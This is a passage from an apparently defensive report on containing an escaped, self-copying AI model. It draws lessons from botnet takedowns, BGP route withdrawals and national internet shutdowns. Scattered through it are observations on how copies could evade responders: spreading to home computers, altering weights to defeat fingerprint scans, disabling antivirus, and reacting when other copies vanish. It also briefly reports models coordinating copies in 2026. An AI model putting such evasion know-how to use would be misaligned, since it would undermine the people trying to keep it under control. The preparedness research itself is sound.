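Identity checks would make it harder for a copy to rent servers on its own, and would give responders someone to contact. They wouldn't stop a person from renting a server for the copy, and they wouldn't prevent a break-in, although a host with good records could tell the victim quickly. They also don't show which model a customer is running, and thousands of verified customers run AI models every day. A host would have a better chance of finding a copy if the developer told it the size of the file and roughly when it had left, because the host could then search its traffic records for a matching transfer.

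### Data centres and personal computers

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider what governments would need to shut down a rogue AI in an emergency. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. In their optimistic scenario, the model has spread to only a few data centres. Responders locate these, for example through the model's internet addresses, and switch the model off. They consider this relatively straightforward technically.

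In their pessimistic scenario, many copies run on consumer hardware or across a botnet. Finding them all could be "very difficult or effectively impossible", and the authors aren't sure that a shutdown would be feasible at all. They suggest researching last resorts, including switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. These measures would affect everyone in the area, including the people responding.

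The same contrast appears in their ratings of how ready various controls are for use. They see no technological hurdles to controls at the data centre, such as switches that disable its chips. They give monitoring or restricting consumer hardware their lowest rating, meaning that no working prototype exists. They also recommend that cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms check customers' identities or require proof that they are human, to make it harder for a copy to gather money and computing power.

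Removing copies at the host is most likely to work against a very large model if someone notices the copying within hours. There would probably be few copies, all in data centres whose operators can be identified and contacted. If those operators cooperated, responders might remove every copy in a day or two, provided they also traced any onward transfers recorded in the logs.

If notice came later, the list of addresses could be out of date before the first host answered. If even one host refused to act, its copy would be free to send itself elsewhere until the upstream networks intervened. A smaller model might already be running on a home gaming computer, with no hosting company to contact.

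## Removing copies scattered over many machines: the record of botnet takedowns

If copies of a model were running on thousands of home and office computers, most of the owners wouldn't know it. Police and security companies have faced much the same problem with botnets since at least 2008. They have often cut infected machines off from the botnet's controllers within days of starting a takedown. They have had much less success cleaning the machines, and several botnets came back within a year.

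### How a takedown works

Ordinary malware contacts its controller at regular intervals to fetch orders, and takedowns exploit that contact. Qakbot, a botnet whose operators sold access to ransomware gangs, had a typical layout. The FBI's search warrant application (Justice Department, 2023) describes three tiers of servers. Every infected machine held a list of 10 to 20 first-tier servers, which were themselves infected computers, and tried to reach them every one to four minutes. Those servers passed messages through the second tier to the third, the server from which the operators gave orders.

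**Seizing command servers** stops the orders at their source. Investigators have to find the servers, and they need the help of a cooperative host or a court in each country where a server is located. The malware stays on the infected machines and keeps trying to contact its servers. If its list of server addresses includes one that the investigators missed, the operators can use that server to send out a new list.

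**Taking over domain names** works against malware that looks up its controller by name. A court orders the registries, which administer endings such as .com, to block the names or hand them to investigators. The operators can't restore contact just by moving to a new server, because the old names no longer lead to them. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) describes using an American court order against about 2,300 domains behind Lumma, a program that steals passwords. This method also leaves the malware in place, and it fails if investigators miss a name the malware still uses.

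Responders then usually point the captured names or addresses at a server they control, called a **sinkhole**. It records which machines connect to it, and internet providers can use those records to warn their customers. The sinkhole must keep running as long as infected machines remain, because anyone who took over the old names could start sending commands to those machines again.

**Sending a removal command** is the only one of these methods that takes the malware off the machine. Responders need control of the channel, any encryption keys, and a command that the malware will carry out. The FBI had already broken into much of Qakbot's infrastructure and obtained its keys. It planned to do the following:

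1. Identify the current first-tier servers.
2. Replace part of the malware on each with an FBI version that the operators could not contact.
3. Redirect those servers to an FBI machine.
4. Have that machine instruct every infected computer that called to download an uninstaller.

Removing botnet malware remotely changes files on other people's computers, so the FBI asks a judge for a warrant. A federal rule lets one judge authorise remote access to damaged computers in five or more judicial districts, so investigators don't need a warrant for each machine.

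The uninstaller left behind any ransomware or password stealers that had arrived through Qakbot. Deleting a model's weights would likewise not undo what the copy had already done on that machine, such as installing other programs or creating accounts.

### Conficker after six years

Conficker, a worm that began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008, provides the best evidence on what happens to infected machines when responders cut them off from their controllers but do not clean them. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed more than five years of records from the Conficker sinkhole.

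Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited, but a third of all machines still lacked it in January 2009. Late that month, Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and academic researchers formed a working group to cut the worm off from its controllers. Every day, a formula in the worm generated 250 new domain names for infected machines to try. The working group had to block all 250, because the operators needed to register only one.

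The group twice made small errors in March, and the operators used them to update part of the botnet. The new version generated 50,000 names a day and could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. In April, the updated machines began offering their owners fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought.

After that the operators largely lost control and abandoned the botnet. Owners, antivirus programs and internet providers were left to clean the infected machines. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, then declined by a median of 37 percent a year across the 62 countries studied. At that rate the number halves about every 18 months, and a million infected machines would take roughly 30 years to fall to one. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the sinkholing began.

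Germany, Japan, Australia and several other countries had national centres that helped owners clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that infections declined faster in those countries. One explanation they consider is that internet providers saw little reason to chase customers about a botnet that no longer did anything. An escaped model would get far more attention at first, but that attention could also fade once a network shutdown had made its copies temporarily harmless.

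A cleaned machine can be infected again if the original flaw remains. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, noted that organisations had cleaned machines of Conficker only to find them infected again after a restart. Neglected machines are also prone to other malware. Asghari and colleagues found that about 15 percent of the addresses recorded for GameOver Zeus, a newer botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records.

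Machines infected by the GameOver Zeus botnet passed instructions among themselves, so there was no central server to seize. In 2014, responders tried to redirect the machines to a sinkhole, a server that responders control. Asghari and colleagues call the result a "tug of war" rather than a definitive takedown. Machines in a sinkhole still carry the malware, so attackers who find a way to reconnect can update them and regain control.

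### Counting addresses and counting machines

Most botnet figures are counts of internet addresses, which can differ from the number of machines by a factor of ten or more. Many providers change their customers' addresses regularly (in Germany, typically every 24 hours at the time of the Conficker study), so one infected laptop can appear in the records dozens of times. In six weeks at the end of 2014, Conficker's sinkhole recorded 12 million addresses, though only about a million machines were infected. The GameOver Zeus sinkhole recorded 1.9 million addresses over the same weeks, probably from far fewer machines. Counts can also be too low, because several machines in an office or household may share one address.

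Dividing the number of machines responders cleaned by the number they had counted therefore gives only a rough estimate of coverage, and the estimate is often too low. It is still the best measure available for most of these operations.

### How many machines a removal command reaches

Emotet spread through spam emails and installed other criminals' malware on the machines it infected. In January 2021, police took control of its infrastructure and replaced a file on one of its servers with their own. Infected machines downloaded the police file as part of a routine update. The file changed the machines' encryption keys and list of servers, so that they contacted police servers from then on.

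Newman (2021), in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, reported the early results to a court on behalf of the FBI. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, more than 45,000 of them apparently in the United States. Between 26 January and 19 February, about 2,000 American computers received the file, around 4 percent of those identified there, although Emotet tried to contact its servers about every 15 minutes.

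Changing addresses may have inflated the count of 45,000, and owners may have cleaned or replaced some of the machines in the meantime. But Newman wrote that thousands of computers known to have been infected had not yet received the file. To receive it, a computer had to be switched on and contact the particular server that held the file.

The Qakbot operation moved faster. Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023) reports that the FBI got its warrant on 21 August 2023 and entered Qakbot's central infrastructure four days later. The Justice Department's 29 August announcement, *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, reported more than 700,000 infected computers. KrebsOnSecurity reported the same day that the operation had removed the malware from tens of thousands of them. Four days after the FBI's entry, then, at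 most about one in seven of the infected computers had been cleaned.

PlugX, a spying tool, was an unusually easy target for responders. One version always connected to the same IP address and had a built-in command to delete itself. Researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over that address in 2023. Their slides, *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), put the cost at $7 and warn that someone else can repurpose a botnet that seems dead. Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* puts the number of infections at about 2.5 million, in more than 170 countries.

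Sekoia worked out how to send the deletion command, but altering computers in other countries could have broken the law there, so it let each government decide whether to go ahead. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for the records, 22 showed interest in cleaning machines, and ten did so. Their campaign sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses.

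The FBI ran its own part of the operation with French help, under nine successive warrants between August 2024 and 3 January 2025. The Justice Department reported removing PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. Its *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure Warrant* says that at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, and that after almost four months the FBI was still cleaning machines at a consistent rate. Either infected machines must have kept coming online, or the worm must still have been reaching new ones.

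The PlugX worm spreads on USB drives. According to SecurityWeek, it would survive on any drive that nobody plugged in during the clean-up, and on computers with no internet connection. A dormant copy of a model on a disconnected disk would also survive, because a clean-up over the network could not reach it.

### How quickly botnets came back

Emotet's operators had new command servers running on 14 November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown. *Emotet Redux* (2022), by the network company Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, reports that another botnet, TrickBot, helped them restart. The number of infected machines barely grew until mid-January 2022, then rose quickly. By early March the team had seen about 130,000 in total across 179 countries, roughly a twelfth of the count before the takedown. The operators evidently found it easier to set up servers again than to infect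 many machines.

Lyons, a reporter for The Register, writes that Qakbot was back three months after its takedown. In *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*, the Justice Department accuses Qakbot's alleged leader, who lives in Moscow, of attacking American companies as late as January 2025. He allegedly tricked employees into granting access instead of using a botnet.

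Lumma recovered fastest. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* (2025) reports only a slight dip in the number of accounts Lumma targeted in May 2025, the month of the takedown. Lumma's infrastructure was growing again within weeks, and targeting returned to its usual level between June and July. Lumma's developer said the authorities had twice remotely erased the main server's disks and backups, but could not confiscate the machine because it was in a country outside their reach. The operators then moved much of their infrastructure to other providers, including Russian ones.

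Later in 2025, someone published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Trend Micro reports that this caused significant upheaval among sellers of such malware, though development of Lumma continued.

### Household devices in 2026

In March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that they had infected more than three million devices, especially routers and webcams. Their operators used the devices to flood websites and networks with traffic and knock them offline, in more than 300,000 attacks according to CyberScoop. American investigators seized servers and domains. News reports of the operation describe no attempt to remove the malware from the infected devices, and few people update their webcams. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Canadian police arrested a man in Ottawa in May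 on suspicion of running Kimwolf.

*FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a later operation against NetNut, in July, also targeted a botnet called Popa. In November, American authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized related domains, according to *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026). Cleaning a hundred servers is a much smaller job than cleaning three million devices in people's homes.

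The table compares the main cases. A dash means that the sources named above give no figure.

| Botnet | Time in use before the action | Who acted | Counted | Cleaned or redirected by command | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | About two months | Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies, researchers | Nearly 1 million machines still infected after six years | None; owners and software cleaned a median of 37% a year | Operators regained part of it in March 2009, later gave up |
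| GameOver Zeus | — | — | 1.9 million addresses in six weeks | — | Attackers and defenders fought over control |
| Emotet | More than three years | Eight countries, according to Security Affairs | 1.6 million worldwide; 45,000 in the US | About 2,000 in the US in the first three and a half weeks | Back in under ten months |
| Qakbot | About four years as a botnet | Seven countries, with help from the security company Zscaler | Over 700,000 worldwide | Tens of thousands in the first four days | Reported back after three months |
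| PlugX | About 11 months from the server's capture to the first US warrant | France, Sekoia, the US and other countries | 2.5 million infections; 45,000 US addresses | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Survives on unplugged drives |
| Lumma | More than two years | Microsoft, the US, Europol, Japan, six other companies | 394,000 in two months | None reported; domains seized | Usual activity within about two months |
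| Four device botnets | Roughly four months of large attacks by Kimwolf | US, Canada, Germany | Over 3 million devices | None reported | One alleged operator arrested after two months |

### What an emergency would and wouldn't speed up

Most of these operations took months or years to prepare. Governments could shorten some of that for an escaped model by assigning more people and asking judges to act at once. The Qakbot takeover came four days after the warrant, but before applying for it, the FBI had to get into the operators' computers, learn how the malware communicated, and test its uninstaller so that it would not damage hundreds of thousands of private machines. With a new kind of replicating program, responders would have to begin this work after the copies had started to spread.

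Removing copies gradually, as the FBI did with PlugX, would also be riskier against a capable model. The gradual approach worked for PlugX because nobody reacted to it. In its affidavit, the FBI asked the court to keep the operation secret because publicity could prompt the hackers to change the malware. Running copies of a capable model might notice other copies disappearing, or read about it in the news, and change their behaviour within hours. Preparing in secret and acting everywhere on the same day would be safer, but preparation gives the copies more time to spread.

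Uncooperative countries might be more willing to help against a model that threatened them too, but the PlugX campaign gives some reason for doubt. It offered governments a free way to remove a foreign spying tool from their citizens' computers, and most of those that asked for the data did not take up the offer. A government might also want to keep a copy of an advanced model found on its territory, whereas nobody had a reason to keep PlugX.

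The owners of machines holding copies would be as hard to reach as the owners of machines in past botnets. A publicity campaign might persuade many of them to install an update, but a third of Windows machines went without the Conficker patch for months while the worm was spreading quickly.

The operators behind Emotet, Qakbot and Lumma remained free to rebuild, and they had the skills, source code and money to do it. If an escaped model were capable enough, any running copy could do the rebuilding itself, so arresting the person who released the model might do little to prevent it.

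### Which cases resemble an escaped model

A takedown works by seizing the channel through which malware receives commands. Some replicating AIs would have such a channel. In the Toronto worm, for example, weaker machines relied on those with GPUs. Responders could target such systems much as they targeted Qakbot.

A self-contained copy needs no orders, so responders may have no command channel to take over and no sinkhole records to consult. Conficker's defenders knew roughly how many machines they had left to clean because infected machines kept contacting their sinkhole servers. Without that contact, responders might have to infer the number of copies from electricity use, network traffic or complaints. If the copies shared a channel to coordinate, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, responders might learn more by watching it for a while than by closing it immediately.

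Other differences help the responders. A copy's large transfers and heavy computing could stand out in a home as well as on a company network, although online backups can look similar. Routers and webcams have far too little memory for even a nine-billion-weight model, so most of the three million devices in the 2026 botnets could not hold one.

Responders may also know which file they are looking for. A developer can calculate a fingerprint of its weights, a short code that identifies the file without revealing its contents, and give it to antivirus companies. Microsoft already distributes a malware removal tool through Windows' automatic updates. If the developer had never released the weights, a match on a stranger's computer would be strong evidence of a stolen copy. A scan could also find dormant copies, whereas the removal commands in the cases above could only reach malware that called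 in.

The fingerprint has two limitations. It changes with any change to the file, and people routinely convert weights into smaller formats to run them on cheaper hardware. It also can't separate rogue copies from legitimate ones if anyone can download the model, as was true of those that copied themselves in the 2026 experiments, because thousands of people legitimately have the same file. A scan would then have to look at what the model was doing, which is harder and more intrusive. Conficker also disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs on the machines it infected, and a model with full control of a computer could do the same.

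Conficker is probably the closest overall match to an AI model that copies itself. It spread by itself, survived the loss of its operators, and stayed on machines whose owners neglected them. PlugX is a better guide to dormant copies. Neither could plan. The nearest precedents for an opponent that responds to each move are Emotet and Lumma, whose human operators did the planning. A capable small model could combine Conficker's persistence with the adaptability of Lumma's operators, and no takedown has dealt with both at once.

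The AI model's size would slow it down but would not help responders find the last few thousand copies on home computers. Responders who couldn't wait years for owners to replace those computers would have to restrict whole networks without knowing which machines held a copy.

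## Withdrawing internet routes: what BGP failures show about speed and reach

Withdrawing a network's routes cuts it off from the rest of the internet without anyone having to disconnect a cable. Networks withdraw routes every day as part of normal operations, so engineers have good measurements of how long a withdrawal takes to spread. Evidence about what happens when a large network drops out all at once comes mostly from accidents.

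### The first minutes of a withdrawal

Suppose copies are running at a hosting company that buys its connection from two upstream networks, A and B. The company's routers send both networks a message withdrawing its addresses, which arrives within a fraction of a second. A's routers delete their direct route. But B had announced that it could reach the company, so A's routers switch to the path through B and announce that path to A's neighbours. B's routers do the same with the path through A. Neither path works, but a BGP withdrawal doesn't include a reason, so a router can't determine which of its other paths relied on the same connection.

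Once these announcements cross, the routers at A and B each detect that the other's path leads back to them, so they discard it and send withdrawals to their neighbours. Routers further away have often stored several longer paths, and they try these one after another, a process called path hunting. When a router has no paths left, it deletes the addresses from its table and drops any packet sent to those addresses.

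Much of the delay comes from a timer that keeps routers from flooding one another with rapidly changing routes. The BGP standard recommends waiting 30 seconds between successive announcements to another network, so each round of path hunting can take half a minute. New routes spread faster because a router can use the first path it receives. Asturiano measured one announcement that reached every monitoring point in 38 seconds. According to CircleID's *How a Routing Prefix Travels Through the Internet*, new routes reach half of the monitored networks within 10 seconds, while withdrawn routes remain visible to at least 10 percent of them for about two minutes.

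*BGP updates in 2025* (2026), from APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, gives more recent averages. A changed route settles in 20 to 45 seconds for IPv4, the older of the internet's two address formats, and 40 to 50 seconds for IPv6. These averages include switches between working paths, so a complete withdrawal probably takes longer.

How long a withdrawn route lasts depends partly on how well connected the network is. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, describes tests of this in *BGP zombies and excessive path hunting* (2025). It withdrew the route to a small block of addresses but kept a route to the larger block containing it. Most major networks took about six minutes to stop using the old route, and Cloudflare has seen other cases last more than ten. When a less connected provider withdrew the route, it lasted only about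 20 seconds, presumably because routers had fewer outdated paths to try. During an outage at the Australian provider Optus, the network monitoring company Kentik saw one withdrawn route take more than 20 minutes to disappear completely.

Six minutes is long enough to send an 18-gigabyte model at one gigabit per second, but not a 119-gigabyte one. A transfer would probably stall before the six minutes were up, because the sender would stop receiving acknowledgements.

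### Routes that stay behind

Sometimes a router fails to process a withdrawal or pass it on, usually because of a software bug or a configuration mistake. Its neighbours then keep a route they should have dropped. *A First Look into Long-lived BGP Zombies* (Xygkou, Chariton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for these stuck routes. The researchers announced 96 different blocks of IPv6 addresses a day to more than 1,700 networks and withdrew each block after 15 minutes. Of the stuck routes they found, 31.4 percent lasted more than three hours, and the longest lasted eight and a half months. Some networks announced a stuck route again months later, which spread it to networks that had never held it.

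Stuck routes are still common. *Hunting stuck routes with the BGP Clock* (Chariton, 2026) reports evidence of them hundreds of times a day, based on a direct view of about 1,500 autonomous systems, roughly 1 percent of the total. A newer addition to BGP should make stuck routes rarer by letting a router close its connection to a neighbour that has stopped processing messages, but not all equipment makers have adopted it.

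A stuck route would rarely keep a copy online. Packets follow it until they reach a router that has deleted the route, and that router drops them or sends them back. In Cloudflare's tests, some packets bounced between two providers until they expired. To get through, a packet would need a working route at every step, including the last one into the withdrawn network. Stuck routes are more of a problem for checking a shutdown from outside, because a network that is fully cut off can still appear in other networks' routing tables.

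### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube, February 2008

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan's government ordered a block on YouTube because of a video it considered offensive. Pakistan Telecom announced a route to 256 addresses, including those of YouTube's website, so that requests would come to its own routers, which discarded them. The announcement should have stayed inside Pakistan, but it reached PCCW Global, one of Pakistan Telecom's upstream networks, which passed it on to the rest of the internet.

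Pakistan Telecom's false route covered addresses that YouTube was announcing as part of a block of 1,024. When two routes cover an address, a router uses the one for the smaller block, so routers around the world preferred Pakistan Telecom's. *YouTube Hijacking*, by RIPE NCC, the internet registry for Europe and the Middle East, shows the false route appearing at 18:47 UTC and reaching its widest spread within two minutes. Brown (2008), in *YouTube Hijacked*, counted 97 networks carrying it by 18:49:30. Most of the internet was then sending its YouTube traffic to Pakistan.

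YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. At 20:07 it announced the same 256-address block, which won back some of the traffic. Eleven minutes later it announced the block as two halves of 128 addresses. Routers prefer the smaller block when they accept routes to both, but few accepted the halves because many networks ignore routes to blocks that small. RIPE NCC later found the full block at 105 of its monitoring points and the halves at 21.

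At 21:01, two hours and 14 minutes after the false route appeared, PCCW removed it by withdrawing every route that originated at Pakistan Telecom. Other Pakistani networks that reached the internet through Pakistan Telecom kept their routes, because PCCW did not disconnect the company entirely.

### CenturyLink, August 2020

On 30 August 2020, CenturyLink, one of the largest carriers in the world, broke its own routing with a filtering rule. It sent the rule through Flowspec, an extension of BGP that operators use to block attacks by sending filters to every router in a network almost instantly. CenturyLink said in a statement, quoted in Qrator Labs' *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet*, that a faulty Flowspec announcement had interfered with BGP itself.

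*August 30th 2020*, by Cloudflare's chief executive (Prince, 2020), describes the outage as seen from another network. At 10:03 UTC, Cloudflare began to lose contact with customers' servers. Within seconds, its systems started moving traffic to other carriers, and by 10:11 they had stopped using CenturyLink in all 48 cities where the two networks connected. Errors halved immediately and then fell to about a quarter of their peak.

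They did not fall further because many hosting companies were connected only through CenturyLink, and because CenturyLink's routers kept advertising routes after customers had withdrawn them. A customer with a second carrier could therefore withdraw its addresses from CenturyLink and still lose traffic, because other networks kept sending packets to CenturyLink.

Global traffic fell by 3.5 percent, and nearly all of the drop came from CenturyLink's own internet subscribers in the United States. The volume of BGP messages across the internet, usually 1.5 to 2 megabytes every 15 minutes, rose to more than 26 megabytes. Prince suspected a loop in which routers received the rule, dropped their BGP connections, lost the rule as a result, reconnected and received it again. The load may have made it hard for CenturyLink's engineers to log in to their own equipment. Several other large carriers disconnected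 from CenturyLink, apparently at its request, which would have reduced the messages its routers had to handle.

According to a status update from about 15:00 UTC, reproduced in Ullrich (2020), *CenturyLink Outage Causing Internet Wide Problems*, CenturyLink had changed its configuration and connections were coming back, but some customers might have to reset their equipment by hand. Prince puts the end of the outage at around 14:30, and Medina and Kesavan (2020), in *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis*, put the full recovery an hour after that.

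### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook cut itself off from the internet on 4 October 2021 during routine maintenance. According to the company's account the next day (Facebook, 2021), engineers ran a command to check the available capacity of its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone, and a bug kept an auditing tool from blocking it.

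Facebook ran its own DNS servers at smaller sites around the world, and had set them to withdraw their routes if they lost contact with the data centres. That is a sensible precaution when one site fails, because users are sent to another. This time every site had lost contact, so they all withdrew their routes at once. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody could reach them to look up facebook.com.

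Medina (2021), in *Facebook Outage Analysis*, dates Facebook's route withdrawals to about 15:39 UTC and writes that other providers saw them immediately or up to ten minutes later. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp all went down, with a claimed 3.5 billion users between them (Madory, 2021, *Facebook's historic outage, explained*). Most of Facebook's routes remained, so counting them would have understated the outage. One large carrier had 309 of the routes in its tables before the outage and 259 during it, and nearly all of the missing ones led to DNS servers. Packets sent along one of the remaining routes reached the edge of Facebook's network, where its routers dropped them.

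The repair took hours because the engineers depended on the network they were trying to fix. They could not reach the data centres remotely, and the separate emergency connection had failed too. Many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS, which was also unavailable. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees' digital badges also stopped working, which locked them out of their offices. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where physical security and routers designed to be hard to modify, even in person, delayed them further.

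Restarting was also risky because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of all users could have damaged electrical systems or crashed the services again. Facebook had rehearsed losing a whole region, but never the entire backbone. It brought services back gradually. Martinho and Strickx found in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that the domain name facebook.com worked again at 21:20 UTC. According to Medina's measurements, most users could not use the service until about 22:45, seven hours after it went down.

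Google had a similar problem in 2019. Maintenance took down the controllers for one region of its network, and Medina writes that engineers could reach those controllers only through the network that was down. The outage lasted about four hours.

### Telegram and route-origin checks, June 2026

A mistake like Pakistan Telecom's now tends to spread much less. Holders of internet addresses can publish a signed record of which autonomous system may announce those addresses. Other networks can compare each announcement with these records, a practice called route-origin validation. CableLabs explains that the check sorts routes into valid, invalid and unknown, and networks that use it normally reject the invalid ones.

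On 16 June 2026, India's government began a week-long block of the messaging service Telegram to stop cheating in a medical entrance exam. The Indian carrier Rcom began announcing Telegram's addresses at 07:17 UTC to discard the traffic, and the false routes leaked abroad, as Pakistan Telecom's had. Madory (2026), in *When Local Blocks Go Global*, found one of the main false routes at only 1.6 percent of the places from which Kentik collects BGP data. Telegram had published records for all its routes, which he thinks is probably why so few networks accepted the false one.

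Some Telegram users outside India still lost service. Telegram announced smaller address blocks to win its traffic back, as YouTube had, but at 16:14 Rcom began announcing those too. *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that some of the routes were gradually disappearing from the global routing tables by about 20:17, 13 hours after the first announcement. Bhatia and Madory both blame the leak on carriers directly upstream of Rcom that did not check route origins.

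These checks don't slow a genuine withdrawal, because there is no announcement to reject. They do hinder a government trying to cut off a server abroad by announcing its addresses, as Pakistan did by accident. That would have worked within two minutes in 2008, but today most large carriers would probably reject the announcement if the address holder had published a record. The protection is still incomplete. APNIC's *Understanding stealthy BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (2025) expects networks to adopt the checks only partially over the next decade, and Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, describes an attack in August 2026 whose false route passed as valid.

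A provider can drop traffic within its own network without announcing a route to other networks. Bhatia found that Airtel, another Indian carrier, was dropping packets for Telegram at its routers. If a hosting company refused to remove a copy, any provider could do the same to all traffic passing through its network to that company's addresses. Telegram was an easy target because it has its own address blocks, whereas a copy at a large cloud company would share a block with other customers.

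### Cutting off a network that holds copies

The table compares the four incidents. Repair times run from the start of each incident.

| Incident | Time to take effect | Reach | Time to repair | Traffic inside the affected network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2008 | 2 minutes | Most of the internet's traffic to YouTube | 2 hours 14 minutes | Probably normal |
| CenturyLink, 2020 | Minutes | 3.5% of global traffic | 4½ to 5½ hours | Probably disrupted |
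| Facebook, 2021 | Minutes | All services, 3.5 billion users | 5½ to 7 hours | Cut between data centres, probably normal within each |
| Telegram, 2026 | Almost immediately, for a small share of traffic | 1.6% of Kentik's BGP sources for one route | About 13 hours | Probably normal |

The last column matters most for a copied model, but it is the least certain because most of the measurements come from outside the affected networks. The false routes in 2008 and 2026 diverted traffic bound for YouTube and Telegram, with no obvious effect on connections between the companies' own machines. CenturyLink's rule disrupted BGP inside its network as well as at the edge, so some of its customers probably lost contact with one another. Facebook lost the links between its data centres. A model running in one of them could probably have kept computing all day, and could have copied itself to other machines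 there.

A responder who wants to withdraw a hosting company's routes needs the cooperation of either the company or all its upstream networks, because a single connection can undo the cut, as it did for McColo. If they cooperate, the company should be almost unreachable from outside within a few minutes, but getting them to agree is likely to take much longer. YouTube took 80 minutes to react to an attack on its own website, even though it had every reason to hurry and needed nobody else's permission.

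Withdrawals are also imprecise. Many networks ignore routes to fewer than 256 IPv4 addresses, so responders can't withdraw a route to just one rented server and will usually cut off its neighbours as well. They also have to withdraw the route to any larger block that contains the same addresses, or packets will keep arriving that way. Most software switches between IPv4 and IPv6 automatically when one fails, so responders have to withdraw the routes for both.

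None of the four incidents shows that engineers could cut off a chosen set of networks and leave the rest working. In three of them, a change meant to be limited spread much further, and in the fourth, a routine check took down an entire company. PCCW's removal of Pakistan Telecom's routes came closest to a precise cut, but it involved only one upstream network and one customer. Egypt had its main providers withdraw their routes in 2011, but it was trying to cut off nearly everyone. Having all the major backbone networks withdraw routes at once would require less precision but far more agreement among them.

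Responders could also lock themselves out, as engineers did at Facebook and, in 2022, at the Canadian provider Rogers. Once the routes are gone, investigators elsewhere can't log in to search the machines for copies, and the hosting company's staff may lose the tools they use to switch servers off. So before withdrawing the routes, the company should have engineers inside the building with working keys, local accounts and a list of the machines to check. It should also test its emergency connection with the main network switched off.

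## Cutting off a whole country: the record of state shutdowns

Withdrawing a hosting company's routes helps only if responders know which company to cut off. A government that doesn't know where the copies are could instead disconnect the whole country. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, though many covered one region or blocked only certain services. Egypt in 2011, Iran in 2019, Afghanistan in 2025 and Iran again in 2026 are among the best-measured national shutdowns. In all four, most international traffic stopped within hours, and in most, a small remainder kept getting through.

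### How a government disconnects a country

The simplest way for a government to cut off its country is to order every provider to disconnect and let each one work out how. This takes no special equipment. Afghanistan has no national censorship system like China's, but Doug Madory of Kentik told DW that the Taliban can order telecom companies to cut the country off.

A provider can comply by withdrawing its routes. All its customers then become unreachable from abroad, including any banks and ministries among them.

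Filtering at the border is more selective, but it works only where most traffic passes through a few gateways that the state controls. Iran has two gateways, run by the state company TIC, which carries most of the country's international traffic, and IPM, a research institute that mainly connects universities. TIC can leave Iran's routes in place and have its routers discard the packets. Madory (2026), in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, argues that Iran now prefers this method because the state can still let chosen people through. The gateway then allows only approved users and services.

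Governments can also switch off mobile networks without cutting fixed lines. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by the Georgia Tech monitoring project IODA, describes how Iran did this every night for about two weeks in 2022, around 100 hours in total. Iran left fixed lines on to limit the economic and political damage.

### What outsiders can measure

Measuring a shutdown from inside the country can be dangerous, so most of the evidence comes from abroad.

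Global routing tables show within minutes when a country withdraws its routes, but they don't show when it filters traffic instead. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, found that 80 to 88 percent of Iran's allocated address blocks stayed in these tables during both of its 2026 shutdowns. But the number of Iranian machines visible to a daily internet-wide scan fell to about 2 percent of normal in the first shutdown and 1 percent in the second.

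**Replies to probes** show whether machines can answer a message from outside. IODA probes about 4.2 million blocks of 256 addresses at least once every ten minutes. Many working machines don't reply to probes, so one missing reply proves little, but a sudden nationwide drop in replies is good evidence of a cut.

Replies to a scan can also be fake. After each of Iran's 2026 shutdowns, the daily scan showed about 3.6 times as many machines as before the first one. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka probed the new addresses and got identical 46-byte replies, even from addresses that can't belong to any device. They concluded that equipment at Iran's gateway was generating the replies, and that most of the roughly three million extra machines did not exist.

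**Traffic volume** shows how much data is crossing the border, at least through the companies that publish figures. Cloudflare sees requests to the websites it serves, and Kentik collects records from its customers' routers. Neither company can tell whether a user is blocked or has given up. In *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026) noticed that the share of automated traffic rose in early January, when Iranian connections were already unreliable. They think people abandoned bad connections while programs kept trying. A copied model would behave like the programs, so a fall in total traffic probably overstates how much a partial cut would hinder it.

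The monitoring group NetBlocks combines several of these measurements into one estimate of national connectivity. All of them measure a country's links to the outside world. IODA says it can't see Iran's domestic network, which is a serious limitation if the copies are inside Iran.

### Egypt, January 2011

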